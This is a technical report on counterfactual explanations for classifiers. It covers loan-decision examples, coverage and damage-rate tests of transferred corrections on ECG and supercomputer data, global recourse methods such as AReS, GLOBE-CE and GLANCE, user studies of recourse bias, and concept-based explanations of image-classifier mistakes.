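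A lender can get around this definition by choosing the criterion afterwards. In another of their examples, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of 25,000. The counterfactual with the fewest changes raises her income to 28,000 and changes her gender to male. If the lender instead scales the features and measures straight-line distance, the closest counterfactual has an income of 26,000, a permanent job and an age of 31, and leaves her gender unchanged. It is only slightly closer than the first (1.025 against 1.044), but both criteria are standard, and an auditor who sees only the second result will find no sign that gender affected the decision.

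Hinns and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could detect such selection in practice. They ran a random-search version of DiCE on a model trained on the widely used Adult dataset. The dishonest provider claimed to choose the counterfactuals with the fewest changes but avoided those that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the full code would have found no discrepancies after checking ten people and eight after checking 100.

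In a larger test, Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, with one run in each pair free to change any feature and the other barred from changing sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so its explanations looked better by that measure. They conclude that fixing and standardising the procedure is a better safeguard than trying to detect selection later.

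### Using a counterfactual to contest a decision

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, examine what this multiplicity means for the person affected and whether a counterfactual gives that person a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The evidence only has to show a serious possibility of error that calls for a review, not prove the decision wrong. They consider three kinds of fault.

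The first is discrimination. Kenji, an invented job applicant, would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The extra year is the smaller change by the employer's measure, so he would normally receive that explanation. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the explanation based on race, because any measure of "smallest" is open to dispute and race should not have counted.

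Finding the relevant counterfactual may take many attempts. A model might reject a non-white woman and still reject her if we change only her race or only her gender, but accept her if we change both. With *n* yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to test, which is seven for three features and 1,023 for ten.

Even the right counterfactual supports a claim about only one person. Huang and Grote stress that it does not directly imply discrimination against the person's whole group. Conversely, a model can perform equally well across groups and still treat one member unfairly.

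The second fault is a failure to generalise. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat or other animal products. This makes sense as a general pattern, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. Even if the model is 95% accurate overall, he has good reason to think his prediction is among the 5% that are wrong. He can only argue this because he knows he has thalassaemia and how it affects iron levels. His case suggests that the hospital should examine the model's predictions for other vegans with thalassaemia, but the hospital would need those patients' outcomes to find out whether the model fails on them too.

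The third is an error in the data. The bank rejects Aisha's mortgage application because it has recorded her debt-to-income ratio as higher than it is. A counterfactual about the ratio would expose the mistake, but she might instead receive one about her savings or her job. Huang and Grote think the bank would do better to ask applicants to confirm their records. Such an error may also reveal nothing about the model, whose decision could have been right for the person described in the record.

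Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own. Kenji could ask about race and then about experience, so the employer could no longer choose the answer that suited it. They acknowledge that someone who can ask unlimited questions may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information, so the number of questions has to be small. People also may not know which of their circumstances matter, so Huang and Grote suggest case workers who know the law, the subject and the model. They leave open how much of this expense is justified.

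This would help people who received wrong decisions, but each person would still be asking about only one decision. Developers can ask about as many decisions as they like and usually have other labelled errors available, so they can test directly whether a fault recurs.

### Trying one correction on similar errors

The test finds a change that corrects one error, then makes the same change to other errors of the same type, meaning those with the same true class and the same wrongly predicted class. The change's coverage is the share of these other errors that it corrects.

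*Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (2020) applied this test to a method called CoMTE. The classifier diagnosed performance problems on a supercomputer from 839 measurements recorded over time. To correct an error, CoMTE picks a correctly classified training example from the true class and copies a few of its measurements into the misclassified example until the prediction changes. The researchers did this for every misclassified test example, then copied the same measurements into the other errors of the same type. On average, a correction worked on more than 40% of them. For one type, in which the classifier confused a busy processor with a problem in the processor's cache, every correction worked on all the other errors.

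*UniCoMTE* extends the method to more kinds of software. Li and colleagues tested it on a classifier that checks electrocardiograms (ECGs), 12-lead recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for six abnormalities. A correction replaces short stretches of one or more leads with the same stretches from a normal recording. The researchers started from one representative error of each of six types, all normal recordings that the classifier had called abnormal.

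| Abnormality wrongly predicted | Errors tested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree atrioventricular block (slow conduction between the chambers) | 49 | 57% |
| Right bundle branch block | 34 | 49% |
| Left bundle branch block | 38 | 47% |
| Sinus bradycardia (slow heartbeat) | 32 | 58% |
| Atrial fibrillation (irregular heartbeat) | 8 | 43% |
| Sinus tachycardia (fast heartbeat) | 35 | 53% |

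A correction found for one recording thus worked on roughly half of the similar errors, which is hard to explain if every error had a separate cause. The individual figures are less certain. The 43% for atrial fibrillation is three out of seven, since one of the eight errors supplied the correction, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 75%. Each figure also comes from a single starting error, and starting from another might have given a different result. The CoMTE experiment avoided that problem by starting from every error in turn.

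The labels are a further weakness. Cardiologists had agreed on the labels of the 827 test recordings, but the classifier made too few errors on these, so Li and colleagues added 3,000 recordings from the training data. A partly automated process had labelled the added recordings. The classifier raised no false alarms for first-degree block or atrial fibrillation on the cardiologists' recordings (its precision was 1.00 for both), so all 57 errors in those two rows must come from the added ones. In some of these errors, the label may be wrong and the classifier right.

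Coverage can mislead even when the labels are sound. Among the recent arrivals with no local credit history, one who earns 70,000 scores 7, and an extra year of history corrects the refusal. Another earns 60,000 and scores 6, so the same extra year is not enough, although the rule treats both unfairly for the same reason. Coverage can therefore be low even when errors share a cause, if some lie further from the boundary than others. High coverage can be just as misleading, since adding 50,000 to everyone's income would reverse most refusals whatever their cause.

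### What the same change does to correct predictions

One way to spot an indiscriminate change is to apply it to inputs that the model already gets right. The damage rate is the share of these inputs that the change makes wrong. Net correction is the number of errors the change repairs minus the number of right predictions it spoils:

net correction = coverage × errors − damage rate × correct predictions

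Take the 40 refused applicants again, and suppose the lender tests what would happen if it treated each credit history as 1.5 years longer than recorded. Only the record changes, so each applicant's true label stays the same. The change approves everyone with a score of at least 6.5. If six of the ten wrongly refused applicants and nine of the 30 rightly refused ones score that high, the results are:

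| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage among errors | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Damage rate among correct refusals | 9 of 30 | 30% |
| Net correction | 6 − 9 | −3 |

Coverage of 60% is higher than any figure in the ECG experiment, but this change would leave the lender with three more mistakes than before. With three correct refusals for every wrong one, coverage has to be more than three times the damage rate for the change to reduce the total number of mistakes. Our two identical applicants are an extreme case, where any change that corrects the wrongful refusal also reverses the correct one because the model's inputs are the same for both.

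The damage rate depends on which correct predictions we count. The lender also approved 54 people who would repay, and a longer history cannot turn an approval into a refusal. If we include them, the damage rate falls from 30% to 9 out of 84, or 11%, though the harm is the same. Correct predictions of the same class as the errors are usually the fairest comparison, because the model's output doesn't show which refusals are wrong. The net correction is −3 either way, but it counts every mistake equally, and a lender may lose far more on a default than by refusing a good customer.

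Neither the ECG experiment nor the supercomputer experiment measured damage to correct predictions, because both applied the transferred corrections only to errors. This damage could easily reverse the result. On the cardiologists' recordings, the ECG classifier's precision for sinus bradycardia was 0.78, or 78 correct detections for every 22 false alarms. If all those false alarms were normal recordings, a correction with 58% coverage would repair about 13 of them. It would do more harm than good if it made the classifier miss more than 13 of the 78 real cases, a damage rate of about 16%.

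Another part of Li and colleagues' study gives some reason to expect damage. They used *UniCoMTE* to change "abnormal" predictions on the test recordings to "normal". Most of the original predictions were correct, and each change took an average of only about three replaced stretches. Seven clinicians then rated some of the altered recordings from correctly classified patients. In two cases of sinus bradycardia, the heart still beat only about 50 times a minute after the change, although the classifier now called the recording normal. In a case of left bundle branch block, the replacement introduced signs of a different abnormality. These cases don't give a damage rate for the six transferred corrections, because the researchers searched for each change separately. Measuring that rate would require applying each correction to recordings from patients who really have the condition and asking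 cardiologists to label the results, because a stretch of someone else's healthy heartbeat may change the true label as well as the prediction.

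## How to find one change that works for many inputs

In *UniCoMTE*, Li and colleagues found each correction on one heartbeat recording and then tried it on similar errors. The corrections worked about half the time. A search that considers all the inputs from the start can choose the change that flips the most predictions. Most such methods target unfavourable predictions, so coverage in this section usually means the share of refusals that a change turns into approvals, whether or not the refusals were mistakes.

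### Why a fixed change trades coverage against cost

Suppose the lender has refused five applicants, who score 7.5, 7, 6.5, 6 and 5. To reach the boundary at 8, they would need to earn 5,000, 10,000, 15,000, 20,000 and 30,000 more, respectively. The table compares two ways of using "earn more" as a shared explanation. Either everyone who benefits earns the same extra amount, or each applicant's increase stops when they reach the boundary. The averages count only the applicants whose prediction flips.

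| Largest rise allowed | Coverage | Average cost, same rise for all | Average cost, each stops at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 40% | 10,000 | 7,500 |
| 15,000 | 60% | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 80% | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| 30,000 | 100% | 30,000 | 16,000 |

If every applicant must make the same increase, it has to be large enough for the applicant furthest from approval. The lender can reduce it only by leaving some applicants out. A small average increase therefore doesn't show that a method is good, because a method that works only for the applicants closest to approval will always have one.

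The main global methods address this problem differently. AReS produces separate rules for separate subgroups, GLOBE-CE can move each input a different distance in a shared direction, and GLANCE provides a small set of fixed changes to choose from.

### Separate rules for subgroups: AReS

Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, introduced AReS, short for Actionable Recourse Summaries. It produces rules in an "if, if, then" form. For the lender, one might be:

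*If* the applicant is a recent arrival, *and if* their income is between 60,000 and 80,000, *then* raise it to 80,000 or more.

The outer condition defines a subgroup. The inner condition describes the applicant's current situation in terms of certain features, and the last part gives new values for those features. An auditor can restrict the outer condition to features such as sex or nationality and compare what each group would have to change.

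AReS builds its rules in three steps:

1. Divide the numerical features into bins, and collect the combinations of conditions that occur often enough in the data (in at least 1% of cases, in the published experiments).
2. Combine them into candidate rules.
3. Search for the set of rules with the highest total score.

The score is a weighted sum,

λ₁*f*₁ + λ₂*f*₂ + λ₃*f*₃ + λ₄*f*₄

where *f*₁ rewards a set for having few applicants whose rule fails to flip the prediction, *f*₂ for having many applicants who match a rule, *f*₃ for changing features that are easy to change, and *f*₄ for changing them only a little. Rawal and Lakkaraju allowed at most 20 rules, seven conditions in a rule and ten subgroups. Finding the best set is computationally intractable for large problems, so AReS uses an approximate search. With three limits, the theory guarantees only about 19% of the best possible score.

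The term *f*₂ counts everyone who matches a rule, even if the rule doesn't work for them. Rawal and Lakkaraju call this count "coverage", but what this report calls coverage is their "recourse accuracy". For a small neural network, recourse accuracy was 99% on COMPAS (data on defendants' risk of reoffending), 97% on bail decisions and 78% on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants. For a random forest on German Credit, it was only 40%. Adding more than about 10 to 15 rules brought little improvement.

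To score a change, AReS also needs to know how hard each feature is to change. Experts find it difficult to put a number on this, so Rawal and Lakkaraju propose asking them which of two features is harder. If *p* is the share of experts who say that feature *i* is harder to change than feature *j*, the costs β satisfy

*p* = e^β*ᵢ* / (e^β*ᵢ* + e^β*ⱼ*)

If three-quarters of the experts think income is harder to change than the number of bank accounts, the cost of changing income is higher than the cost of changing the number of accounts by ln 3, or about 1.1. But Rawal and Lakkaraju generated the comparisons in their experiments at random, so we can learn little about real applicants from the costs they report.

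They also warn that AReS can report biases that do not exist and hide real ones, especially in small subgroups. They advise running it several times with different settings, showing each rule's accuracy beside the rule, and investigating any apparent bias before acting on it.

### One direction, different distances: GLOBE-CE

In GLOBE-CE, Ley and colleagues write the counterfactual for an input *x* as

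*x*′ = *x* + *k*δ

The direction δ is the same for every input, and the number *k* sets how far each one moves. If δ is "1,000 more income", the five applicants above need *k* = 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30. The method finds δ and *k* as follows:

1. Draw many random directions, all with the same cost.
2. Add each one to every refused input, run the model and count the flips.
3. Keep the direction with the highest coverage.
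4. Move each input along this direction in small steps, and record the smallest *k* that flips its prediction.
5. If too many inputs remain, add further directions that reach them.

In the experiments, changing a category had a cost of 1, as did moving a numerical feature by one-tenth of its range. Ley and colleagues sampled directions at a cost of 2 and then multiplied them by values of *k* from 0 to 5, so no change could have a cost above 10. Because step 3 compares directions at a single cost, it may favour a direction that works for inputs near the boundary over one that would work better for inputs further away.

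Multiplying a direction by *k* makes obvious sense for income but not for a category such as account status. GLOBE-CE represents a feature with four categories as four numbers, with a 1 for the applicant's category and 0 for the others. It adds *k*δ to the four numbers and takes the largest as the new category. Ley and colleagues prove that the result is always a simple rule. If *m* is the category with the largest entry in δ, an applicant in category *i* switches to *m* once

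*k* > 1 / (δ*ₘ* − δ*ᵢ*)

and otherwise stays put. Take δ = (0.5, 0, 0.25, 1). Applicants in category 2 switch to category 4 when *k* passes 1, those in category 3 when it passes 1.33, and those in category 1 when it passes 2. As *k* grows, the rules therefore come into force one after another, and a chart can list them in order. Ley and colleagues give a chart of five rules for German Credit, shown here with each feature's categories as numbers:

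| Change of category | Total coverage | Newly flipped | Average cost | Cost for those newly flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account status: 2 to 4 | 33.5% | 33.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Account status: 3 to 4 | 36.0% | 2.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Account status: 1 to 4 | 81.2% | 45.2% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Telephone: 2 to 1 | 83.7% | 2.5% | 1.02 | 1.80 |
| Employment: any other to 4 | 93.9% | 10.2% | 1.12 | 1.95 |

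Moving everyone to the fourth account status turns 81.2% of the refusals into approvals. The last two rules have nearly twice the recourse cost, but few applicants need them, so the average cost rises only to 1.12. No change in this direction reverses the remaining 6.1% of refusals.

A developer can learn about the model from the chart even where the chart's recommendations are bad advice. The dataset's documentation lists "no checking account" as the fourth account status. If the chart numbers the categories in the same order, its main recommendation is to close one's checking account. A developer would learn from this that the model relies heavily on a single feature, and might want to know why.

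Ley and colleagues compared GLOBE-CE with AReS on four datasets. These are the results for neural networks:

| Dataset | AReS coverage | AReS time | GLOBE-CE coverage | GLOBE-CE time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 51% | 101 s | 66% | 7 s |
| German Credit | 73% | 2,712 s | 85% | 2 s |
| Default Credit | 7% | 7,984 s | 98.5% | 4 s |
| HELOC | 5.4% | 9,999 s | 93% | 5 s |

HELOC contains applications for credit secured on a home, and all 23 of its features are numerical. AReS has to divide each one into bins and search combinations of bins, which explains much of the gap. A faster version of AReS written by Ley and colleagues reached 52% in 109 seconds. On German Credit, where most features are categorical, the original AReS did slightly better than GLOBE-CE when the model was a logistic regression (85% against 82%).

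AReS's average cost on HELOC was 1.0, compared with 4.3 for GLOBE-CE. The difference is an example of the effect described above, because AReS reached only one in 19 refused applicants.

### A short menu of actions: GLANCE

A single direction may be less simple than it looks when each input has to move a different distance along it. "Earn more" is one direction, but the five applicants need five different amounts. *GLANCE* (Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues, 2026) counts each amount as a separate action, and by that count GLOBE-CE produced 67 actions for one model on COMPAS. *GLANCE* aims for a small set of fixed actions, from which each person takes the one that works and requires the least change.

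The best shared action may not be the best for any individual. We return to the version of the loan rule that gives no credit for history beyond five years. As before, 20,000 of income or three years of history counts as one unit of cost.

- The applicant with an income of 55,000 and one year of history does best with 1.5 more years, at a cost of 0.5.
- The applicant with an income of 25,000 and six years of history gains nothing from more history and does best with 5,000 more income, at a cost of 0.25.
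- The cheapest single action that works for both is 5,000 more income and one more year, at a cost of 0.58.

A method that collected the best local explanations and picked from among them would never find the third action. GLANCE tries to find good shared actions by grouping people who could use similar ones:

1. Divide the refused inputs into many small clusters with similar features.
2. Find several different counterfactual changes for the centre of each cluster.
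3. Merge the two clusters with the smallest combined distance, which is the distance between their centres plus the distance between their average changes. Pool their changes.
4. Repeat step 3 until only the desired number of clusters remains.
5. For each cluster, keep the change that flips the most members.

Step 3 can group applicants who look quite different but would benefit from the same change, whereas clustering on features alone would separate them. Step 5 doesn't factor in cost, so GLANCE would choose a change that flips 100% of a cluster at an average cost of 2.3 over one that flips 98% at a cost of 1. Kavouras and colleagues deliberately left cost out because it depends on the field, and users can add it.

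Every method was then limited to four actions and tested on five datasets with three types of model. GLANCE flipped at least 95% of the unfavourable predictions in all 15 combinations. GLOBE-CE flipped far fewer in some cases. For a neural network on HELOC, its coverage averaged 47%, with a standard deviation of 45 points across splits of the data. For a logistic regression on the same data, it flipped 99.9% at an average cost of 0.66, compared with 1.55 for GLANCE. A logistic regression has a straight decision boundary, so a single direction works for every input.

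Whether many sizes are a problem depends on the reader. An applicant only needs to know their own amount, and GLOBE-CE can give it. Someone who has to approve a lending policy may prefer four fixed actions to a direction and a list of distances. When Kavouras and colleagues asked 55 people, mostly PhD students and machine-learning researchers, to rank the outputs, three actions from GLANCE ranked well above either version of GLOBE-CE. The study measured preference and didn't test whether people understood the model any better.

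### Comparisons on the same data

In the CEL benchmark, Furman and colleagues ran AReS, GLOBE-CE and a version of GLANCE with a single group. GLOBE-CE and GLANCE flipped all or nearly all of the predictions, while AReS was only moderately successful. On Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, AReS had a validity of 0.17, meaning that only about one change in six flipped the prediction. Kavouras and colleagues found similarly weak results with the faster version of AReS, which covered 6% to 12% of cases on Adult.

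Furman and colleagues attribute AReS's failures to its search for one fixed change that suits everybody, but this is only part of the explanation, because AReS can give up to 20 different rules. Its reliance on bins and common combinations of values probably contributes too.

They also use the result to argue for subgroups. With several groups, GLANCE was as valid as the local methods and changed fewer features than the global ones, because each change had to suit fewer people. But GLOBE-CE and single-group GLANCE also had near-perfect validity across whole datasets. The results are therefore evidence against fixed rules that are too small or too narrow, which a global method can avoid by varying the size of the change or making it large enough. Single-group GLANCE produced more distant counterfactuals, as the trade-off between coverage and distance would suggest, so subgroups are a way to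 keep changes small without losing coverage.

The benchmark's other group-wise method, T-CREx, expresses its changes as rules. Its counterfactuals were more plausible than GLANCE's and closer to the original inputs, but very few of them changed the model's prediction. GLANCE's counterfactuals were less realistic than those of local methods, because a change that suits inputs at the centre of a group can give inputs at its edge unusual combinations of values.

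Many group methods also have to repeat their search when someone new joins the group. *Optimal Transport Group Counterfactual Explanations* avoids this by learning a function that maps any member to a counterfactual while keeping the total change across the group small. The lender could then apply the same function to new applicants.

### Shared directions for images

Adding the same numbers to the pixels of every photograph would rarely produce a meaningful change, because the same object appears in different places in different photographs. In *Global Counterfactual Directions*, Sobieski and Biecek (2024) instead use a diffusion autoencoder, a generative model that compresses an image into a list of numbers and can rebuild the image from them. They found directions in this compressed space that flip a classifier's decisions across a whole dataset. Finding such a direction took only one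 image and the classifier's outputs.

The formula is still *x* + *k*δ, but *x* is now the compressed image. The entries of δ have no names such as "income", so a person has to compare pictures before and after the change and decide what the changes have in common. If the change adds a smile and also lightens the hair, the person can't tell from the pictures alone which of the two the classifier responds to.

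### Unequal costs of recourse

Auditors use global methods mainly to look for recourse bias, by comparing what different groups would have to change. Ley and colleagues point out that this comparison is only as reliable as the search that finds the changes. Suppose the refused applicants in two districts all need to earn 10,000 more. If the search finds this change for one district but only "earn 20,000 more" for the other, the auditor will see a bias that doesn't exist. The auditor will miss a real bias if one district needs 20,000 more and the search also returns 20,000 for the other, which needs only 10,000. Low coverage causes the same errors, because the few applicants a rule reaches may not be typical of their district. A fair comparison therefore needs a search that finds close to the smallest change for nearly everyone in both groups.

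Comparing two large groups can also hide differences within them. *Subgroup fairness based on shared counterfactuals* (Kuratomi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm called CounterFair to find subgroups within sensitive groups whose members share the same counterfactual. An auditor can then check whether some parts of a group face greater bias than others.

Ley and colleagues tested whether people could spot recourse bias in the output of AReS or GLOBE-CE. They recruited 24 people with a background in machine learning and assigned half to each method. Seven failed a question that checked whether they understood the concepts. After evening up the groups, the researchers analysed eight responses for each method.

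One of the two models was a decision tree that could mislead, because its recourse bias was against men even though its rules were harder on women. To be accepted, people needed healthcare and had to meet other conditions, which cost 3 for a woman to fulfil and 2 for a man. But 90% of the rejected women lacked only healthcare, at a cost of 1, while 90% of the rejected men lacked only the other conditions, at a cost of 2. If the remaining 10% of each sex were in the opposite position, the average cost would be 1.2 for women and 1.9 for men.

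| Model | Method | Noticed a bias | Described it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | AReS | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Decision tree | GLOBE-CE | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Support vector machine | AReS | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Support vector machine | GLOBE-CE | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

For the decision tree, participants needed to know how many people each rule applied to, which GLOBE-CE showed them and AReS didn't. The difference in correct answers is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people (*p* ≈ 0.001 by Fisher's exact test). The second model, a support vector machine, was biased against foreign workers, and GLOBE-CE's costs were close to the true minimum. The result for this model, four correct answers against none, is weaker evidence (*p* ≈ 0.08). Everyone in the study saw a global explanation, so it didn't test whether global explanations are better than local ones.

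### Shared explanations against individual ones

Rawal and Lakkaraju compared global rules with local explanations. They built a model that required people of one race to change twice as many features, and showed each of 21 participants either AReS's rules or an average of many local explanations. Of those who saw the rules, 90% noticed the bias and 70% described it correctly. Of the ten who saw averaged local explanations, two noticed it and none could describe it.

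The comparison favoured AReS because the biased model was a set of two-level rules, the same form as AReS's output. Rawal and Lakkaraju then repeated the test with 36 more people on two ordinary kinds of model. For a neural network, 89% of participants noticed the bias with AReS and 56% described it correctly, compared with 44% and 11% without AReS. For a logistic regression, 89% noticed the bias with either method, but 67% described it correctly with AReS and 44% without it. The percentages fit groups of nine people, so the difference between 67% and 44% is two participants.

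A larger study found much less difference on another task. Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023) got the idea for *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* from dairy farmers who were trying out a model that predicts udder infections. The farmers often saw warnings about several similar cows at once and wanted one explanation for all of them. The researchers' algorithm takes five similar cases, finds a local counterfactual for each with DiCE, and notes which features change most often. It then tries values of those features from cases in the other class and keeps the pair of values that flips the prediction for the most cases. Every case gets the same new values, so the size of the change can differ between cases. Someone who works 40 hours a week and someone who works 22 might both be told "if you had worked 50 hours".

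To test this, Warren and colleagues asked 207 people to predict a model's output on the Adult data. Participants first practised on 40 cases, seeing the model's answer and an explanation after each, then predicted 40 new cases without help.

| Explanations during practice | Accuracy on the new cases |
|---|---|
| A separate counterfactual for each case | 81.6% |
| A counterfactual shared by five similar cases | 83.9% |
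| The same, with a note that the cases were related | 83.2% |

Neither the overall difference between the three conditions (*p* = 0.84) nor the difference in how much people improved (*p* = 0.20) was statistically significant. The researchers report "modest but definite improvements" based on a separate test for a rising trend (*p* = 0.013). For that test, they assumed that people who got the note would do best, but those people came second on average. Participants were already about 80% accurate during practice, which left little room for a clear effect. The same four researchers later published a conference paper on user tests of these shared explanations, *Explaining Multiple Instances Counterfactually* (Warren, Delaney and colleagues, 2024).

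The two sets of results can both be right. A summary of rules seems to help people see an unequal burden across a population, while sharing target values between similar cases makes little difference to how well people predict the next case. Neither study tested whether people could find a model's mistakes, and Warren and colleagues used only cases the model had classified correctly.

### When a global explanation is a guarantee

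Under the methods above, a change counts as "global" if it works on much of a dataset. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper use a much stricter standard. They begin with nine properties one might want explanations to have and work out which can hold together. The compatible combinations lead to five types of counterfactual.

Their example is a small classifier that uses the weather and a friend's favourite activity to predict where to take the friend. It predicts the beach whenever it is hot. It predicts the mountains if the weather is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise, it predicts the cinema.

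| Type | Scope | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | A class | Unless it is hot, the prediction is never "beach". |
| Global sufficient reason | A class | If it is hot, the prediction is never "cinema". |
| Sceptical necessary reason | One input | On a mild day with a climber, any other weather would change the prediction. |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | One input | On a freezing day with a reader, hot weather would change the prediction, whatever the friend liked. |
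| Credulous sufficient reason | One input | On a freezing day with a reader, a love of skiing would change the prediction. |

A credulous reason works for the given input but may fail for others. For example, on a mild day, the prediction for a skier is still "cinema". Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods produce credulous reasons, including those that look for the closest counterfactual.

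They also prove that no method can have every desirable property. For example, a method cannot always explain every prediction while naming only values that all members of the predicted class share. The four cases in the class "cinema" have neither the weather nor the activity in common, so there is no shared value to name. Global necessary reasons are short and informative, but many classes have none. Global sufficient reasons always exist, but there may be very many of them.

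Under the original loan rule, an income of 80,000 is a global sufficient reason against refusal, because it guarantees approval whatever the applicant's history. "Earn 10,000 more" isn't one, even if it would reverse most of the refusals in the lender's records. A change from AReS, GLOBE-CE or GLANCE might have 100% coverage and still carry no guarantee, because coverage is measured on a sample and the next applicant could be an exception. A proof that holds for every possible input is rarely feasible for a large model, so coverage should be measured on inputs that weren't used in the search. Amgoud and Cooper name one 2022 paper as the only notable earlier work on global counterfactuals, which leaves out all three methods.

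### Dependence on a feature and errors

The German Credit chart is strong evidence that the model depends on account status, since changing that feature alone flips 81.2% of the refusals. It doesn't show that any of the refusals were wrong. If account status is a good guide to who will repay, the model should use it. Recourse bias is similarly ambiguous. Applicants from one district may need a larger rise in income because the model underestimates their chance of repaying, or because more of them would default. The larger requirement may be unfair in either case, but the lender has errors to correct only in the first.

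The true labels are needed to tell whether a change corrects the model's errors. For the five applicants at the start of this section, adding 10,000 to each recorded income approves the two who score 7.5 and 7, so the coverage is 40% and the cost is 10,000 regardless of who would repay. If those two are the only applicants who would repay, the change corrects every error and approves no one who would default. If only the applicants who score 6 and 5 would repay, it corrects no errors and approves two people who would default.

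AReS, GLOBE-CE and GLANCE all start from the model and a list of inputs, so a developer with true labels can give them only the inputs the model got wrong. In the earlier table of 100 applicants, these are the ten wrongful refusals out of 40. GLOBE-CE would then look for the direction that corrects the most errors, as do methods fitted to errors alone. Its search would not protect the 30 correct refusals, so the developer would still have to measure the damage rate.

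## How to learn corrections from a model's mistakes

If a developer ran GLOBE-CE on the lender's ten wrongful refusals, it would return a change in income or credit history. Pixel changes rarely explain why a model classified a zebra as a hunting dog, so methods that learn from image classification mistakes need a set of concepts people recognise, such as stripes or snow.

### A correction made of concepts

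Abid and colleagues' method, conceptual counterfactual explanations (CCE), treats the classifier as two parts. The lower part, *b*, turns an image *x* into internal features, and the upper part, *t*, turns those features into a predicted class. CCE changes the features, not the image.

The developer first has to find out which change in the features amounts to "more stripes". For each concept:

1. Collect about 100 images that show the concept and 100 that don't.
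2. Run them through *b* to get their features.
3. Fit a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the two sets with a flat boundary and leaves as wide a gap as it can on either side.
4. Store the direction at right angles to this boundary. Moving an image's features that way adds the concept, and moving them the other way removes it.
5. Drop the concept if the SVM is right on less than 70% of images held back for checking.

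The stored directions form the concept bank. Abid and colleagues began with 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur, and kept 168. CCE needs access to the classifier's internals but not to its training data, because the example images can come from any dataset.

For a misclassified image with true label *y*, CCE then looks for a weight *w*ᵢ for each concept direction *c*ᵢ:

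min over *w*:  loss(*y*, *t*(*b*(*x*) + Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ)) + α Σ |*w*ᵢ| + β √(Σ *w*ᵢ²)

The loss falls as the model gives the true label a higher probability. The α term pushes most weights to zero, so the explanation includes only a few concepts, and the β term discourages very large weights. Each direction is scaled so that a weight of 1 adds the largest amount of that concept seen in the concept's example images. For the zebra, stripes get a large positive weight, and polka dots get a negative one.

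Without further limits, the optimiser could add stripes to an image that is already full of them. CCE therefore bounds each weight. If the concept's SVM finds the concept in the image, the weight cannot be positive, and if the SVM finds it absent, the weight cannot be negative. The amount added also has a ceiling:

*w*ᵢ ≤ (*d*max − *d*) / *d*max

Here *d* is the image's distance from the concept's boundary, negative on the side without the concept, and *d*max is the largest distance in the examples. If *d*max is 4 and the zebra photograph lies at −1, the weight for stripes can go up to 5/4 = 1.25. If the photograph lies at 2, the SVM already classifies it as striped, so the limit is 0.

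Abid and colleagues illustrated the effect of these limits with a model whose training images showed dogs only with water or with a bed. When the model misclassified a dog standing in water, the method without the limits still suggested adding water. With the limits, the score for water dropped.

### Twenty planted flaws

To test whether CCE finds the real reason for a mistake, Abid and colleagues built models with known flaws. They trained each of 20 models to recognise five animals from 750 photographs, in which one animal always appeared with the same object or setting, such as dogs in snow, so that the model learned a spurious correlation. The model trained on dogs in snow recognised 76% of dogs in snow and 12% of dogs elsewhere. Other models relied much less on the correlation. The one trained on elephants near buildings recognised 82% of elephants with a building and 72% without.

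The researchers then ran CCE on 50 misclassified photographs per model, all without the companion. On average, CCE ranked the planted concept in its top three for 95% of the photographs, compared with 73% for an earlier method called CoCoX and about 2% for a random choice of three concepts. A simpler version of CCE, which tries one concept at a time, averaged 91%. But for the model trained on dogs with chairs, the simpler version ranked the chair in its top three for 36% of the photographs, compared with 98% for the full method.

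A single mistake was usually enough to reveal the flaw, which seems to contradict the earlier warnings about local explanations. This result is mostly due to how the researchers built the models. Every training photograph of the affected animal contained the companion, and the concept bank contained the matching concept. The researchers also retrained only the classifier's last layer, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features. Adding a fixed amount of snow to the features therefore changes the "dog" score by the same amount in every photograph, so any photograph shows much the same dependence. Developers have no reason to expect such a uniform flaw in an ordinary model.

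Abid and colleagues relaxed two of these conditions. In one test, they varied the share of training images with the planted link. CCE still found the link in most of the 20 scenarios once that share reached about 20%. In the other test, they removed the planted concept from the bank and averaged the rankings over 50 mistakes per model.

| Planted link | Top five concepts once the right one was missing |
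|---|---|
| Dogs with beds | Sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
| Dogs in snow | Mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| Bears with chairs | Food, candlestick, plate, lamp, fabric |
| Elephants with buildings | Horse, cow, pedestal, car, bucket |

The paper describes such lists as hints, and the list for beds certainly is one. The list for snow is harder to interpret without already knowing the answer, and nothing in the list for elephants suggests a building. When the bank lacks the right concept, the method still returns five names, which look as definite as the right ones would.

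The same problem arises when the model has no planted flaw. The researchers showed the same photographs to a control model trained on the animals in mixed settings. In 17 of the 20 scenarios, CCE never put the tested concept in the top three. But it identified water for 66% of the bird photographs and horses for 50% of the dog photographs. Water may help any model recognise a bird, so it is a plausible correction whether or not the training data were unusual. A high score for a concept is therefore much more informative when the concept doesn't also score highly for a comparable model without the suspected flaw.

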